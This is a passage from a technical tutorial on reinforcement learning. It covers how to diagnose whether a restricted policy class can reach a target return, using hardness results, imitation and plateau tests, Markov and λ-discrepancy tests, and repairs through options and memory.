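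If the agent can return to the same observation, it can try both actions there repeatedly, work out which track it is on, and then do the same for earlier steps. The algorithm of Krishnamurthy and colleagues uses such resets to build a small table of states and transitions in which every policy in Π has nearly the same return as in the real task. It then uses the table to pick the best policy. Designers of game-playing programs and simulated robots can often provide resets, but a physical robot can seldom return to an exact earlier situation.

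### When computation is the obstacle

Even an agent that knows every transition and reward may be unable to compute a good policy in reasonable time. Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, a result that Kaelbling (1996) and *Learning Policies with External Memory* both cite.

A quiz based on 3-SAT illustrates why. It uses a logical formula made up of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇", each with three different variables. Each episode uses one clause chosen at random. The agent assigns values to the clause's variables one at a time, seeing only the name of the current variable, and earns 1 if its answers make the clause true. An agent that could see the clause would always succeed, so J* = 1.

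A deterministic memoryless policy assigns a fixed value to each variable, and its return is the fraction of clauses that the assignment makes true. A randomised policy cannot beat the best assignment, because its return is an average over assignments. At τ = 1, the problem is misspecified exactly when no assignment makes every clause true. Deciding whether this is the case requires solving 3-SAT, although checking the return of any one policy is easy. At τ = 0.8, the problem is never misspecified, because an agent that answers by flipping a coin makes each clause true with probability 7/8.

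Better features do not necessarily remove the difficulty. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) assumes that the agent has a simulator and that the value function of every policy in a set Π is exactly linear in known features. If Π consists of greedy policies, finding one within 0.05 of the best in Π is NP-hard. If Π consists of soft-max policies, the computing time must grow almost exponentially in the cube root of the number of features, assuming that no randomised algorithm can solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Both proofs encode a version of 3-SAT in the task. Efficient algorithms exist if the features represent the values of all policies, including those outside Π.

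NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many actual tasks are easier. Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, tested an ordinary learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), on four partially observed problems from earlier papers. Sarsa resembles Q-learning, but its target uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next. Sarsa(λ) adds an *eligibility trace* for each observation–action pair, which is set to 1 when the agent visits the pair and is then multiplied by γλ at every step. Each new error changes the estimates of all recent pairs in proportion to their traces, so an action can receive credit for a reward that arrives many steps later.

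Loch and Singh used λ = 0.9 in all four problems. The last column shows what an agent achieved with access to the full state or with memory.

| Problem | Deterministic memoryless policies | Sarsa(0.9), memoryless | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| grid with obstacles, total steps to the goal from 46 starts | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 416 | 404, full state |
| office with 89 states, runs that reach the goal | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 77% | 58.6%, memory |
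| small maze, reward per step | 4,096 | 0.024 | 0.12, memory |
| shuttle between two space stations, reward per step | 243 | 1.02 | 1.81, memory |

In the small maze and the shuttle problem, Loch and Singh evaluated every deterministic memoryless policy and confirmed that Sarsa had found the best one. In the grid problem, Sarsa matched the result of an exhaustive method that is guaranteed to find the optimum. The office problem had too many policies to check, but Sarsa's policy reached the goal more often than the policies found by the earlier methods that used memory.

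The learning shortfall relative to deterministic memoryless policies was therefore zero in at least three of the problems. The approximation gap was small in the grid and large in the maze and the shuttle problem. When the agent in the maze also received its previous observation, its reward rose from 0.024 to 0.1124 per step. In the shuttle problem, adding the two previous observations raised the agent's reward from 1.02 to 1.804. A better search over deterministic memoryless policies could not have produced either improvement.

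With one previous observation, the maze has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, as many as the lock has sequences. Loch and Singh checked every policy and confirmed that Sarsa had again found the best one in less than a minute of computing time. The maze is easier to search because a partly good policy gets more reward than a bad one, whereas a lock sequence with 19 correct presses gets none.

Loch and Singh suggest that eligibility traces help because the effects of hidden state often cancel out over longer periods. Two states that look alike may give conflicting evidence about an action after one step, but the total reward up to the goal is unambiguous. They did not prove this, and four small problems cannot show how often good memoryless policies are easy to find.

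### Four causes of a low return

The table lists four causes of a low return and what each responds to. A single agent can suffer from several at once.

| Cause | Example | Part of the shortfall | What helps | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing information | the corridor of identical cells | approximation gap | memory if the past reveals the state, otherwise a new feature or sensor | more data, or a larger network with the same input |
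| inexpressible policy | the four rooms with a linear rule | approximation gap | a richer formula, or features that combine existing ones | more data or a better optimiser |
| too little data or exploration | the 20-step lock | learning shortfall | more episodes, demonstrations, a simulator, or rewards for partial progress | a larger policy class |
| hard search | the quiz about clauses | learning shortfall | more computation, new starting points, or a different algorithm | more data, once the agent can evaluate every policy |

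## How to diagnose a misspecified problem

An engineer can show that a problem is not misspecified by finding one policy in Π whose return reaches τ, but showing that it is misspecified requires ruling out every policy in Π. A proof can do this, as in the four rooms, and so can an exhaustive search if Π is small enough. Neither is usually possible for a neural network, so the engineer has to build a case from several tests. Any of these tests can give a *false alarm*, which suggests misspecification where there is none, or a *miss*, which fails to detect it.

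The first step is to rule out programming errors, because a bug can keep the return low with any state representation. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) describes automatic checks for faults such as wrongly calculated Q-learning targets and abnormal weights or gradients. The engineer also needs to measure the return accurately. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of at most 0.016. Anyone who picks the best of many trained policies should measure its return again on new episodes, since the highest of many noisy averages is usually too high.

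### Train with the full state

In a simulator, the engineer can give the agent the complete state, including variables it will not receive in use. If the agent then reaches τ, an acceptable full-state policy exists, so the task itself is not too hard. This result does not show whether Π contains an acceptable policy.

A failure is harder to interpret, because an agent with the full state can also learn badly. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks on only the positions or only the velocities of simulated robots, and compared them with memoryless networks trained on the full state, using 30 runs of each. More often than not, the recurrent networks did better, for example when they observed only the positions of a four-legged robot or a two-legged walker. The full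 state includes everything in the partial observations, so the memoryless networks' lower scores must have come from the network or the training. In several later experiments, Tao and colleagues therefore gave the full-state agent a recurrent network too.

A success can also mislead if τ is higher than any agent could achieve with the available sensors. One of Tao and colleagues' tasks is a version of Battleship in which four ships cover 14 cells of a 10 × 10 grid. The agent loses 1 point per shot, cannot fire at the same cell twice, and gains 100 points when it has hit every ship cell. An agent that sees the ships needs 14 shots and scores 86. One that fires at random needs about 94 shots on average and scores about 6. An agent that remembers its hits and misses can do better than random firing, but it still has to search for the ships. Tao and colleagues therefore took their upper benchmark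 from a strategy that uses only beliefs about where the ships are. That benchmark estimates J_H rather than J*.

### Fit a good policy into the class

Once the engineer has a good full-state policy, the next test is to train a policy in Π to imitate it. The engineer records the states the full-state policy visits and the actions it takes, then trains the policy in Π to predict those actions from the limited state representation. This is supervised learning, so it does not depend on finding reward through exploration. If the imitating policy's return reaches τ, the problem is not misspecified, and any earlier failure to reach τ was a failure of learning.

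*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* divides the gap between an expert and its imitator into optimisation error, error from having too few demonstrations, and *misspecification error*, which remains because Π does not contain the expert's policy. Even a large misspecification error does not make the problem misspecified in the sense used here, because Π may contain a different policy that is good enough.

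The number of actions the copy gets wrong is also a poor guide to its return. In the corridor of three identical-looking cells, the expert goes right, left, right. A memoryless copy must go right with the same probability in every cell.

| Probability of going right | Agreement with the expert | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | never reaches the goal |
| 0.67 | 56% | −12 |
| 0.59 | 53% | −11.66 |
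| 0.50 | 50% | −12 |

The copy of the expert that makes the fewest mistakes is the only one that never reaches the goal. A copy that matches the expert's action frequencies goes right two thirds of the time and does no better than flipping a coin. If τ were −11.8, this second copy would fail even though Π contains an acceptable policy.

False alarms can be larger when the best limited policy uses actions that the expert never takes. In the earlier example with a cautious third action, a memoryless copy of the full-state expert never takes that action, so it averages −45 instead of −1.

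Robotics researchers often meet this difficulty because they train a "teacher" on the full simulator state and then a "student" on the robot's actual sensors. *RAIL* (2026) notes that if the teacher relies on variables the student cannot recover, no student policy can match its decisions. Its method restricts the teacher to information that both can obtain. This also makes the copying test more informative, since the teacher's extra information can no longer cause a failure. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compares copying a full-state expert with learning directly from partial observations, and reports that copying needs less computation but can fail in well-documented ways.

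*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* proposes a measure that depends on rewards rather than on matching actions. It considers the states that the expert visits and asks how much an agent could improve its current policy there if it could choose any action. It then subtracts the improvement that is possible within Π. The largest such difference, over all current policies in Π and all rewards under consideration, is the *policy completeness error* ε_Π. If tasks last H steps, the paper's algorithm falls short of the expert by at most

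H·ε_Π + H²·ε + H·√(ln|R| / n)

where ε is the error of the policy optimiser, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and n is the number of training rounds. Only the first term remains after unlimited training. It can be small even when the copy often disagrees with the expert, provided that Π offers other actions that are nearly as good. In practice an engineer can seldom calculate ε_Π, so the formula explains why disagreement can be harmless but does not replace measuring the return.

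An experiment with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze illustrates the point. In one version, a barrier blocked the expert's route, so the robot had to find a different one. In another, a time limit prevented the robot from reaching the second half of the maze. Policies trained only to copy recorded actions did poorly. In the more strongly misspecified version, agents that also practised failed to solve the maze whether they began at the normal start or from states on the expert's route. Agents that practised from states visited by the best feasible policy solved it. The experimenters already had that policy, whereas an engineer making a diagnosis does not. Still, the result suggests taking a policy that failed after learning to copy the expert and training it further by reinforcement learning, with some practice runs starting from states that weaker but feasible policies reach.

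Even querying an expert may not find the best policy in Π. The paper adapts a lower bound from Jia and colleagues in which the agent can ask for the expert's exact action value in any state. For some policy classes that do not contain the expert, an algorithm still needs about as many queries as there are policies in the class, which can be 2^H, to come within ¼ of the optimum. A failed search therefore does not prove that Π has no acceptable policy, however good the expert is.

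### Look for a persistent plateau

A misspecified problem limits the return that any policy can achieve, so the third test is to train for longer, with several random seeds and several algorithms, and see whether the returns level off at the same value below τ. If they level off at different values, every run except the best has a learning shortfall, and the best may have one too.

Training for longer does not always rule out a learning shortfall. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) studies plateaus in PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. With standard settings, the return stopped improving after fewer than ten billion steps. With over a million parallel copies of the environment, and the size of each small update unchanged, it kept rising for up to a trillion steps. Changing one step size during training could cause or end a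 plateau. An engineer who only trained for longer with the standard settings would have seen a stable ceiling that was not caused by Π.

Agreement between seeds is also weak evidence if all the runs share the same bias. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, analyses a control task simple enough to solve exactly. The agent observes and controls one number, v, while a hidden number, z, keeps pushing v away from zero. The agent's policy is to push back with a force proportional to v, and it learns only the constant of proportionality, k, called the gain. Its penalty increases with both v² and the square of the force.

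The best controller with memory has a cost of 0.199. The best memoryless one has a gain of 1.65 and a cost of 0.220, which is 10.4% higher. A standard *actor–critic* method, in which a learned value function (the critic) guides changes to the policy (the actor), moves away from this gain. Its average update keeps raising the gain until it reaches 24.8, where the cost is about 0.30, 35% above the best memoryless cost. If a cost of up to 0.25 is acceptable, Π contains an acceptable policy, but learning moves away from it. Gözel started six runs at the best gain. After 1.2 million steps, all six had reached similar, worse policies, with gains of 4.82 ± 0.03.

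The critic causes the problem even though its formula can represent the true values exactly. It cannot attribute the continuing fluctuations in v to z, so it overestimates how fast costs grow as v moves away from zero. At the best gain, it estimates a curvature of 16.7, when the true value is 1.11. Including more steps of observed costs before using the critic's estimate removed the bias, but adding memory did not help. The algorithms in a plateau test should therefore differ in how they estimate values, and at least one should use complete observed returns.

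Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, made an early attempt to separate such sources of error. They used eight small tasks where they could calculate Q* exactly, then replaced parts of Q-learning one at a time with exact calculations. Their most idealised version updates every state and action with the true dynamics, so it has no sampling error. They compared its final value estimates with the closest fit to Q* that the same network could achieve. For small networks, the learned estimates were often much worse than this fit. One likely reason is that the network has to represent every intermediate estimate as well as Q* itself.

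In another experiment, Fu and colleagues used sampled data and changed only how the algorithm chose or weighted its samples. The average return ranged from 17% to 45% of the optimal policy's with two layers of 16 units, and from 21% to 51% with two layers of 64 units. The sampling method therefore mattered more than the fourfold difference in width. Estimates grew without limit, a failure theorists had long worried about, in only 0.9% of the experiments with networks. The comparison cannot measure the approximation gap directly, because Fu and colleagues measured the best fit to Q*, which need not give the best policy in Π.

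A plateau test can also miss a misspecified problem, because a return that is still rising slowly when the engineer's budget runs out may level off below τ long afterwards.

### Train separate policies

The fourth test is to train a separate policy for each task or region and compare these policies with a single policy trained on all the tasks or regions. If the separate policies succeed and the single one fails, each part of the problem can be solved on its own, but the parts may require different policies.

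The cause depends on whether the agent has the information the engineer used to divide the problem. In the four rooms, suppose that one linear policy handles the two rooms with x₁ = 0 and another handles the two with x₁ = 1. Within each pair, the right action depends only on x₂, so both policies can act perfectly. The agent already observes x₁, so the original failure must have come from the linear formula rather than from missing information. With the two levers, a separate policy for each task earns 10, while a single memoryless policy averages 5. This division uses the identity of the task, which the agent does not know, so the failure comes from missing information.

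False alarms arise because separate policies are often easier to learn than a single one. If an engineer cuts the 20-step lock into four stretches of five presses and rewards completing each one, each separate policy has only 32 sequences to try instead of 1,048,576. The separate policies soon succeed while the single one fails, even though Π contains a perfect policy for the whole lock. To make the comparison fair, the single policy should have the same starting points, the same intermediate rewards and as much training as all the separate policies together. If it still fails, it should be trained to copy the separate policies by supervised learning. If one policy in Π can copy them all and still reach τ, the problem is not misspecified.

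The test misses problems in which every part has the same fault. If the agent in the four rooms observes only x₁, dividing the rooms by x₁ does not help, because each policy still covers two rooms that look identical but need different actions. Each policy passes both of its rooms with probability at most ¼, so the chance of passing all four is still at most 1/16.

### Add memory, features or capacity one at a time

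In the last of the five practical tests, the engineer changes the policy class Π by adding memory, a sensor reading or network capacity, and checks which addition raises the return above the threshold τ.

The result suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, because these changes also affect learning. Tao and colleagues found that wider networks improved the return of a walker that observed only velocities, though the gains diminished as the width rose from 32 to 256 units. In a maze, using 256 parallel environments instead of 64 generally helped, even with the same total number of steps. An engineer who adds memory and changes one of these settings at the same time cannot tell which change mattered.

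Tao and colleagues call a task *memory improvable* if agents with more state information do better than agents with less when other factors are roughly equal. They built a benchmark, POBAX, from tasks with this property. In its simplest task, the agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor and has to turn the correct way at the far end. The reward is 4 for a correct turn and −0.1 for a wrong one. Without discounting, an agent that remembers the signal gets 4, while one that has to guess averages 1.95. The larger tasks include Battleship, mazes and robots controlled from single camera images. Tao and colleagues tested three methods with memory, with 30 runs in each task. All three did better than the memoryless agent and worse than the agent with more information. They left one maze out of the benchmark because its rewards were too hard for all three methods to find.

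A recurrent agent may achieve a higher return without using its memory, because a recurrent network can be easier to train, as in the comparison with full-state robots. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), which examines tasks for teams of agents, therefore sets two conditions. The recurrent agent must achieve a significantly higher return than a memoryless one under matched training, and its memory must influence its decisions. The paper tests the second condition by measuring how much information the agent's memory adds about its action beyond what the current observation provides.

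Another useful check is to vary how much of the state is hidden. *Remember what you did?* (2026) does this for robots that learn to handle objects from demonstrations. Its memory method had a larger advantage when more of the state was hidden, and had no disadvantage when the current image was enough to determine the right action. More demonstrations could not make up for the missing memory. This pattern is much better evidence of missing information than a uniform gain across all tasks.

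Adding memory can also fail to help an agent that needs it, because the agent has to learn what to remember. In the same paper, the worst way of training the memory scored 46%, because later updates erased what the memory module had learned before the policy could use it. In an earlier benchmark, memory had appeared not to help in games such as Battleship. Tao and colleagues got different results, which they attribute to details of tuning and testing, and they note that many such studies kept the default settings.

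Changing one thing at a time can fail when a problem has two faults. Suppose the agent in the four rooms observes only x₁ and uses a linear rule. Neither adding x₂ nor enlarging the network raises its best return above 1/16, but with both changes it can pass every time. If no single change works, the engineer should make all the changes together and then remove them one by one.

### Statistical tests for missing state

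Researchers have also developed tests for missing state that use recorded data and don't require training a new policy. If the current observation is a Markov state, earlier observations and actions don't improve predictions of the next observation.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, turn this into a formal test. Let X be the current observation and action, and let f and g be functions of the next observation and of the previous observation and action. One learned model predicts f from X, and another predicts g from X. If the data are Markov, the errors of perfect predictions are unrelated:

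E[(f − E[f|X]) · (g − E[g|X])] = 0

The test checks such conditions for many randomly chosen wave-shaped functions f and g, at several time lags. The average remains zero if either of the two models is exactly right, so the test is less sensitive to errors in them. If the test rejects the Markov property, the engineer adds the previous observation and action to the input and tests again.

Shi and colleagues applied the procedure to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. Each hour, the observation consisted of blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise, and the action was the amount of insulin. With one, two, three and four hours of measurements as the input, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. The test selected four hours, the shortest history with a p-value above their threshold of 0.01. They also learned a policy for each length of history from three patients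 and estimated its return from the records of the other three, averaging over all 20 ways of dividing the six.

| Hours of measurements | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| 1 | −90.8 |
| 2 | −57.5 |
| 3 | −63.8 |
| 4 | −52.6 |
| 5 to 10 | between −65.1 and −54.9 |

The selected length had the best estimated return, though no patient followed the policy. If a return of −60 were acceptable, two hours would be enough, even though the test firmly rejected the Markov property at that length. The test can detect missing information, but it does not take τ into account.

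The test is less reliable when no fixed length of history fully captures the hidden state. Shi and colleagues tried it on a problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agent hears it on the correct side 70% of the time. At a significance level of 0.1, the test detected the hidden state in well over half of the simulations in almost every setting, but it could still fail to do so in a substantial share. More recorded episodes improved detection. When the observation included the tiger's location, false rejections stayed close to the intended rate.

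A newer method, from *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026), gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no answer. It first uses a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. Two linear models then predict the remaining errors, one with the two previous steps and one without. The score is the proportion by which including the previous steps reduces the squared error.

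Mysore tested the score on 16 combinations of six simulated tasks and three learning algorithms. The observations contained noise that carried over from one step to the next, at six strengths with ten seeds each. The score rose significantly with the strength of this carry-over in only 7 combinations and fell in 8. In tasks with few observed variables, the random forest had already captured the signal that the second stage was supposed to find. Yet agents trained with the noise had significantly lower returns in 13 of the 16 combinations, so a score near zero is weak evidence that nothing is missing. In a separate experiment on balancing a pole with part of the state hidden, the score did detect the problem, and a policy with access to past observations recovered the lost return.

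All such tests can raise false alarms about irrelevant information. If a lamp in the corner of a robot's camera image repeats a pattern every three steps, past images help to predict the next one, but the robot can safely ignore the lamp. The tests also miss hidden state that can't be predicted from the past. If an agent has to guess the colour of a new face-down card each time, the problem is misspecified at τ = 0.8, but the agent's record is perfectly Markov because earlier cards don't help to predict the next reward.

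### The λ-discrepancy

Another way to detect missing state is to estimate the same values by two methods that agree only when the observations are Markov. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) does this with *temporal-difference learning*, or TD(λ), which estimates the value of a fixed policy. With λ = 0, the target is the next reward plus the estimated value of the next observation, which treats the observation as if it were the state. With λ = 1, the target is the whole return the agent goes on to receive, which doesn't require that assumption. The *λ-discrepancy* is the size of the difference between the estimates for two values of λ.

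The corridor of three identical cells shows how the difference arises. Let the agent go right with probability 0.5. The expected returns from the three cells are then −12, −10 and −6. On average the agent spends 6 steps in the first cell, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, so when it receives the single observation, it is in these cells with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Averaging the observed returns gives

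½(−12) + ⅓(−10) + ⅙(−6) = −10.33

One-step learning uses only the overall chance that a step ends the episode. This happens when the agent is in the third cell and goes right, which has a probability of 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. The estimate v must satisfy

v = −1 + (11/12)v

and so v = −12. The discrepancy between the two estimates is 1.67. One-step learning treats every step as equally likely to end the episode, whereas in reality an agent in the third cell is much closer to the goal than one in the first.

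Allen and colleagues define the discrepancy using action values, which differ here too. One-step learning gives −11 for going right and −13 for going left, while averaging returns gives −10 and −10.67. They prove that the discrepancy is zero in any MDP, and that if it is nonzero for one policy in a given problem, it is nonzero for almost every policy. The engineer therefore does not need a good policy to run the test.

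However, a discrepancy does not show that no acceptable policy exists. When only the first and third cells look the same, the best memoryless policy does as well as the best policy that can tell all the cells apart. Yet under the same random policy, the discrepancy is larger for the middle cell than for the single observation in the original corridor.

| Cells that look the same | Observation | One-step estimate | Average return | Approximation gap |
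|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | any cell | −12 | −10.33 | 8.66 |
| first and third | first or third | −12 | −10.5 | 0 |
| first and third | middle | −13 | −10 | 0 |

In the four rooms, the test makes the opposite error and misses a misspecified problem. Each room has its own observation, so the observations are Markov. For an agent that flips a coin in every room, both methods give values of 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so the discrepancy is zero. It is zero for every other policy too, although the problem is misspecified for a linear rule. The test checks only the input, so it cannot detect a formula that fails to use it. The engineer should estimate the values with a table or a flexible network. With a linear formula, the two methods could give different results only because the formula cannot fit the values.

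The discrepancy can also be zero when state is missing. In Allen and colleagues' "Parity Check" task, the agent sees two colours in succession, then has to go up if they belong to the same family and down otherwise. At the junction, a memoryless agent can only guess, and by symmetry every observation has an expected return of zero under both methods. Allen and colleagues consider such cases rare, and found that adding almost any randomly chosen one-bit memory breaks the symmetry and reveals a discrepancy. But memory does not expose hidden state that is drawn afresh each time, as with the face-down cards, because the observations then behave exactly like those of an MDP with random rewards.

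The discrepancy can nevertheless help to explain a plateau. In a task where a rover has to collect good rocks from a 15 × 15 grid, Allen and colleagues' ordinary recurrent agents learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved. Agents with the same kind of memory did better when training also penalised the discrepancy. The plateau therefore came from how the agents were trained, and comparing the ordinary recurrent agents with agents without memory would not have shown the benefit of memory.

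### From symptoms to causes

The following procedure starts from an agent whose return stays below τ.

1. **Check the program and the reward.** Fix any bugs first. If the agent earns a high reward but the outcome in the target problem is poor, correct the reward, because a larger Π will not help.
2. **Train with the full state.** If the agent reaches τ, go on to step 3. If it does not, try a recurrent network, other settings and demonstrations before concluding that the task is too hard or τ too high.
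3. **Copy the good policy into Π, then improve the copy by reinforcement learning.** If its return reaches τ, the problem is not misspecified. Work on exploration, data or the algorithm instead.
4. **Keep the input and enlarge the network.** If this succeeds, the old formula was probably too limited. Separate policies for regions that the agent can recognise provide a second check.
5. **Add past observations and actions.** If this succeeds, the agent probably lacked information that its past contains. A Markov test can suggest how many steps to include, and a large λ-discrepancy is a reason to try memory even if the first attempt fails.
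6. **Add hidden variables from the simulator, one at a time.** If one of them raises the return above τ when memory did not, the agent probably needs a sensor for it.
7. **If no single change works, combine them.** Once the agent reaches τ, remove the changes one by one to find out which are necessary.
8. **Try to copy the successful policy back into the original Π.** A policy from step 4 is an especially good teacher, because it uses the same input as the original. If the copy reaches τ, the added parts only made learning easier. If repeated attempts with different algorithms and starting points fail, the engineer has good reason, though not proof, to treat the original problem as misspecified.

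## Repairing a misspecified problem

An engineer who has good reason to think that no policy in Π reaches τ can either accept a lower return or enlarge Π. Repairs that enlarge Π differ in which policies they add and in how much more data, computation or hardware the agent then needs.

### Dividing the state space

Mankowitz and colleagues keep the simple form of policy but use several such policies instead of one. Their algorithm, IHOMP, divides the state space into cells and learns one *option* for each cell. An option is a sub-policy with a rule for when it stops. In IHOMP, an option stops when the agent leaves its cell, and the new cell's option takes over.

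1. Divide the state space into m cells and give each one an arbitrary option.
2. Estimate V(s), the return from each state under the current set of options.
3. Pose a local problem for one cell. Its episodes end when the agent leaves the cell, and the agent then receives a final reward equal to the estimated value of the state it enters.
4. Solve the local problem with any reinforcement-learning algorithm that produces a policy of the permitted form, and replace the cell's option with the result.
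5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each cell in turn, and go through all the cells K times.

The algorithm changes one option at a time because the value of each option depends on the others. If all the options changed at once, the final rewards in step 3 would refer to options that no longer existed.

In the grid version of the S-shaped corridor, suppose all five options initially point down and the algorithm updates them in order from start to goal. In the first round, the first four options can earn nothing in any direction, so they don't change. The fifth learns to go right to the goal, which gives the left end of the top row a value of 0.99³, or 0.97. In the second round, the fourth option can earn this value by leaving its cell at the top, so it learns to go up. One more option learns its direction in each later round, and after five rounds the agent follows the best route and earns J* = 0.86.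 If the algorithm had started with the cell nearest the goal, one round would have been enough.

### What the guarantee is worth

Mankowitz and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the combined policy's return from any state falls short of the best possible by at most

mη/(1−γ)² + ε

Here m is the number of cells. The *misspecification error* η is the largest amount, over all cells and starting states, by which a learned option falls short of the best possible policy for its local problem. The user can choose any tolerance ε, however small, as long as the number of rounds K is at least log_γ(ε(1−γ)).

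With four cells, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the first term is 4, and no return can exceed 10. Reaching an ε of 0.1 requires 44 rounds, and the theorem then guarantees only that the loss is at most 4.1, even though each option is within 0.01 of the best for its cell. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, η would have to be 0.00225 or less. At γ = 0.99, the first term is 400 and no return can exceed 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

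The bound can also greatly overstate the number of rounds needed. In the S-shaped corridor, η is 0 because a straight line is the best policy within each stretch. With ε = 0.01, the theorem's bound is 917 rounds, but five are enough.

A high η may mean that the permitted form is too simple for the cell or that training did not find the best option of that form, because η measures the option the algorithm actually learned. Mankowitz and colleagues remark that an exact solver would make η zero, but this holds only if the permitted form can express a best policy for every cell. Smaller cells usually reduce η but increase m. If the value estimates in step 2 are wrong by up to ν, η + ν replaces η in the bound.

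### Experiments with fixed and learned cells

In Puddle World, an agent has to cross a square to a goal while avoiding two puddles. Mankowitz and colleagues allowed only policies that use the same action probabilities everywhere, and no such policy did well. With one option for each cell of a 2 × 2 grid, IHOMP came close to the best known return after two rounds. A 3 × 3 grid gave better results than a 4 × 4 grid because its boundaries fit the puddles better, so the number of cells is a poor guide to the quality of a division.

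In Pinball, a harder task, the agent must steer a ball around obstacles. The policy is linear in five features: a constant, the ball's two coordinates and its two velocities. No single policy of this form solved the task in the experiment. Twelve options with the same five features solved it, but their return was below the optimum. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the obstacles, the nonlinear dynamics and the choice of cells.

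A bad division can leave the problem misspecified. In the Two Rooms task, the agent has to get round a wall, and each option again uses fixed action probabilities. With two badly placed cells, the agent became trapped behind the wall. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore added a rule that lets the agent switch options within a cell. Let Q(s,j) be the return from continuing with option j in state s, and let V(s) be the return from the best option there. The agent interrupts option j when

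Q(s,j) < V(s) − ρ

where the margin ρ discourages needless switching. If the best option is worth 0.82 and ρ is 0.05, the agent continues with an option worth 0.80 but abandons one worth 0.70. The agent learned where to switch and reached the goal. It also used its rightward option in a second region, where the original division had not assigned it. The bound for IHOMP still holds with this rule.

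Mankowitz and colleagues go further in ASAP, which learns the options and the boundaries between them at the same time. It places K flat boundaries, called hyperplanes, in the space of features. These create up to 2ᴷ regions with one option each. The boundaries are soft, so near one of them the agent may use the option from either side. If p(i|s) is the probability of using option i in state s, and σᵢ(a|s) is the probability that option i then takes action a, the overall policy is

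π(a|s) = Σᵢ p(i|s) σᵢ(a|s)

Policy gradient adjusts the weights of both parts together. It converges to a policy that no small change improves, but that policy may not be the best one.

In a two-room task, ASAP needed about 35,000 episodes to learn a nearly optimal policy with one boundary. Starting from what it had learned, it then took 5,000 episodes to learn a mirror-image version of the task. Adding a second and a third boundary did not improve the final return, and it took more computation because each boundary doubles the number of options. In every case, ASAP relied mainly on two options. In simulated football, it learned different regions when the boundaries could depend on a defender's position. ASAP learns where to place the boundaries, but the engineer still has to choose the features that define them.

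### Do options solve what a single policy cannot?

Options succeed because they enlarge the policy class Π. In the IHOMP experiments, Mankowitz and colleagues compare a set of options with a single "flat" policy that fails, but the options together also form a single policy. The current state determines the cell, the cell determines the option, and the option determines the action probabilities. ASAP's formula is also explicitly one policy over states.

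The four rooms show exactly what they add. Suppose that one linear option handles the rooms with x₁ = 0 and chooses action 1 when x₂ − ½ is positive. The other handles the rooms with x₁ = 1 and chooses action 1 when ½ − x₂ is positive. Multiplying each score by an indicator for its cell and adding the results gives

(1 − x₁)(x₂ − ½) + x₁(½ − x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½

This is the same linear rule with the product feature x₁x₂ that solved the task earlier, so splitting the rooms by x₁ and adding the product feature are the same repair. Similarly, a single linear policy for Pinball could match the twelve options if it had 60 features, one for each combination of a cell and an original feature.

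The cell's index is also information about the state. In Puddle World, the flat policy does not receive the agent's location, while the combined policy depends on which quarter of the square the agent is in, so the experiment compares policies with different inputs. A single policy that also received the cell's index would have been a fairer comparison, but the main experiments do not include one. The need for the index also means that an agent can use such options only if it can tell which cell it is in, which is impossible in the corridor of three identical-looking cells.

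The method still has practical advantages over adding 60 features. Each local problem has few weights, and an engineer can solve it with an existing algorithm. Changing the option in one cell doesn't affect the actions in other cells. This restores some of the freedom to choose separately in each state, which the theorem for MDPs relies on. The agent can also reuse an option in several places, as it learned to do with ASAP in a three-room task.

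Interruption with a positive margin ρ can give the agent a small memory. Two options may both be good enough to continue in the same state, so the agent's action can depend on which one it was already using. A function of the current state cannot express this dependence. The memory brings no benefit when the agent sees the full state, but it can help when different states look alike to it.

### Adding memory

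If the agent's input leaves out information that its past contains, memory can supply it. Sinha and Mahajan treat every form of memory as an *agent state* z. After taking action aₜ and observing yₜ₊₁, the agent updates it by some rule φ:

zₜ₊₁ = φ(zₜ, yₜ₊₁, aₜ)

The policy then chooses an action based on z alone. For example, z can be a list of the last few observations or a belief state.

A memory is as good as the full history if, together with the next action, it predicts both the expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. In the example with two states and one observation, remembering only the last action meets both conditions. Once the agent has acted, its last action reveals the state and so the reward for each action, and the memory's next value is the next action.

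A memory that nearly meets the conditions loses little. Let ε be the average error in the predicted reward, and let δ be the average error in the predicted probabilities of the next memory, added up over all its possible values. Both averages discount later steps. A policy that is optimal for these predictions falls short of J_H by at most

2/(1−γ) × (ε + γδρ)

where ρ is now half the difference between the highest and lowest values that the predictions imply. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this is at most 20ε + 90δ. An error of 0.01 in the probabilities can therefore cost up to 0.9 out of a possible 10.

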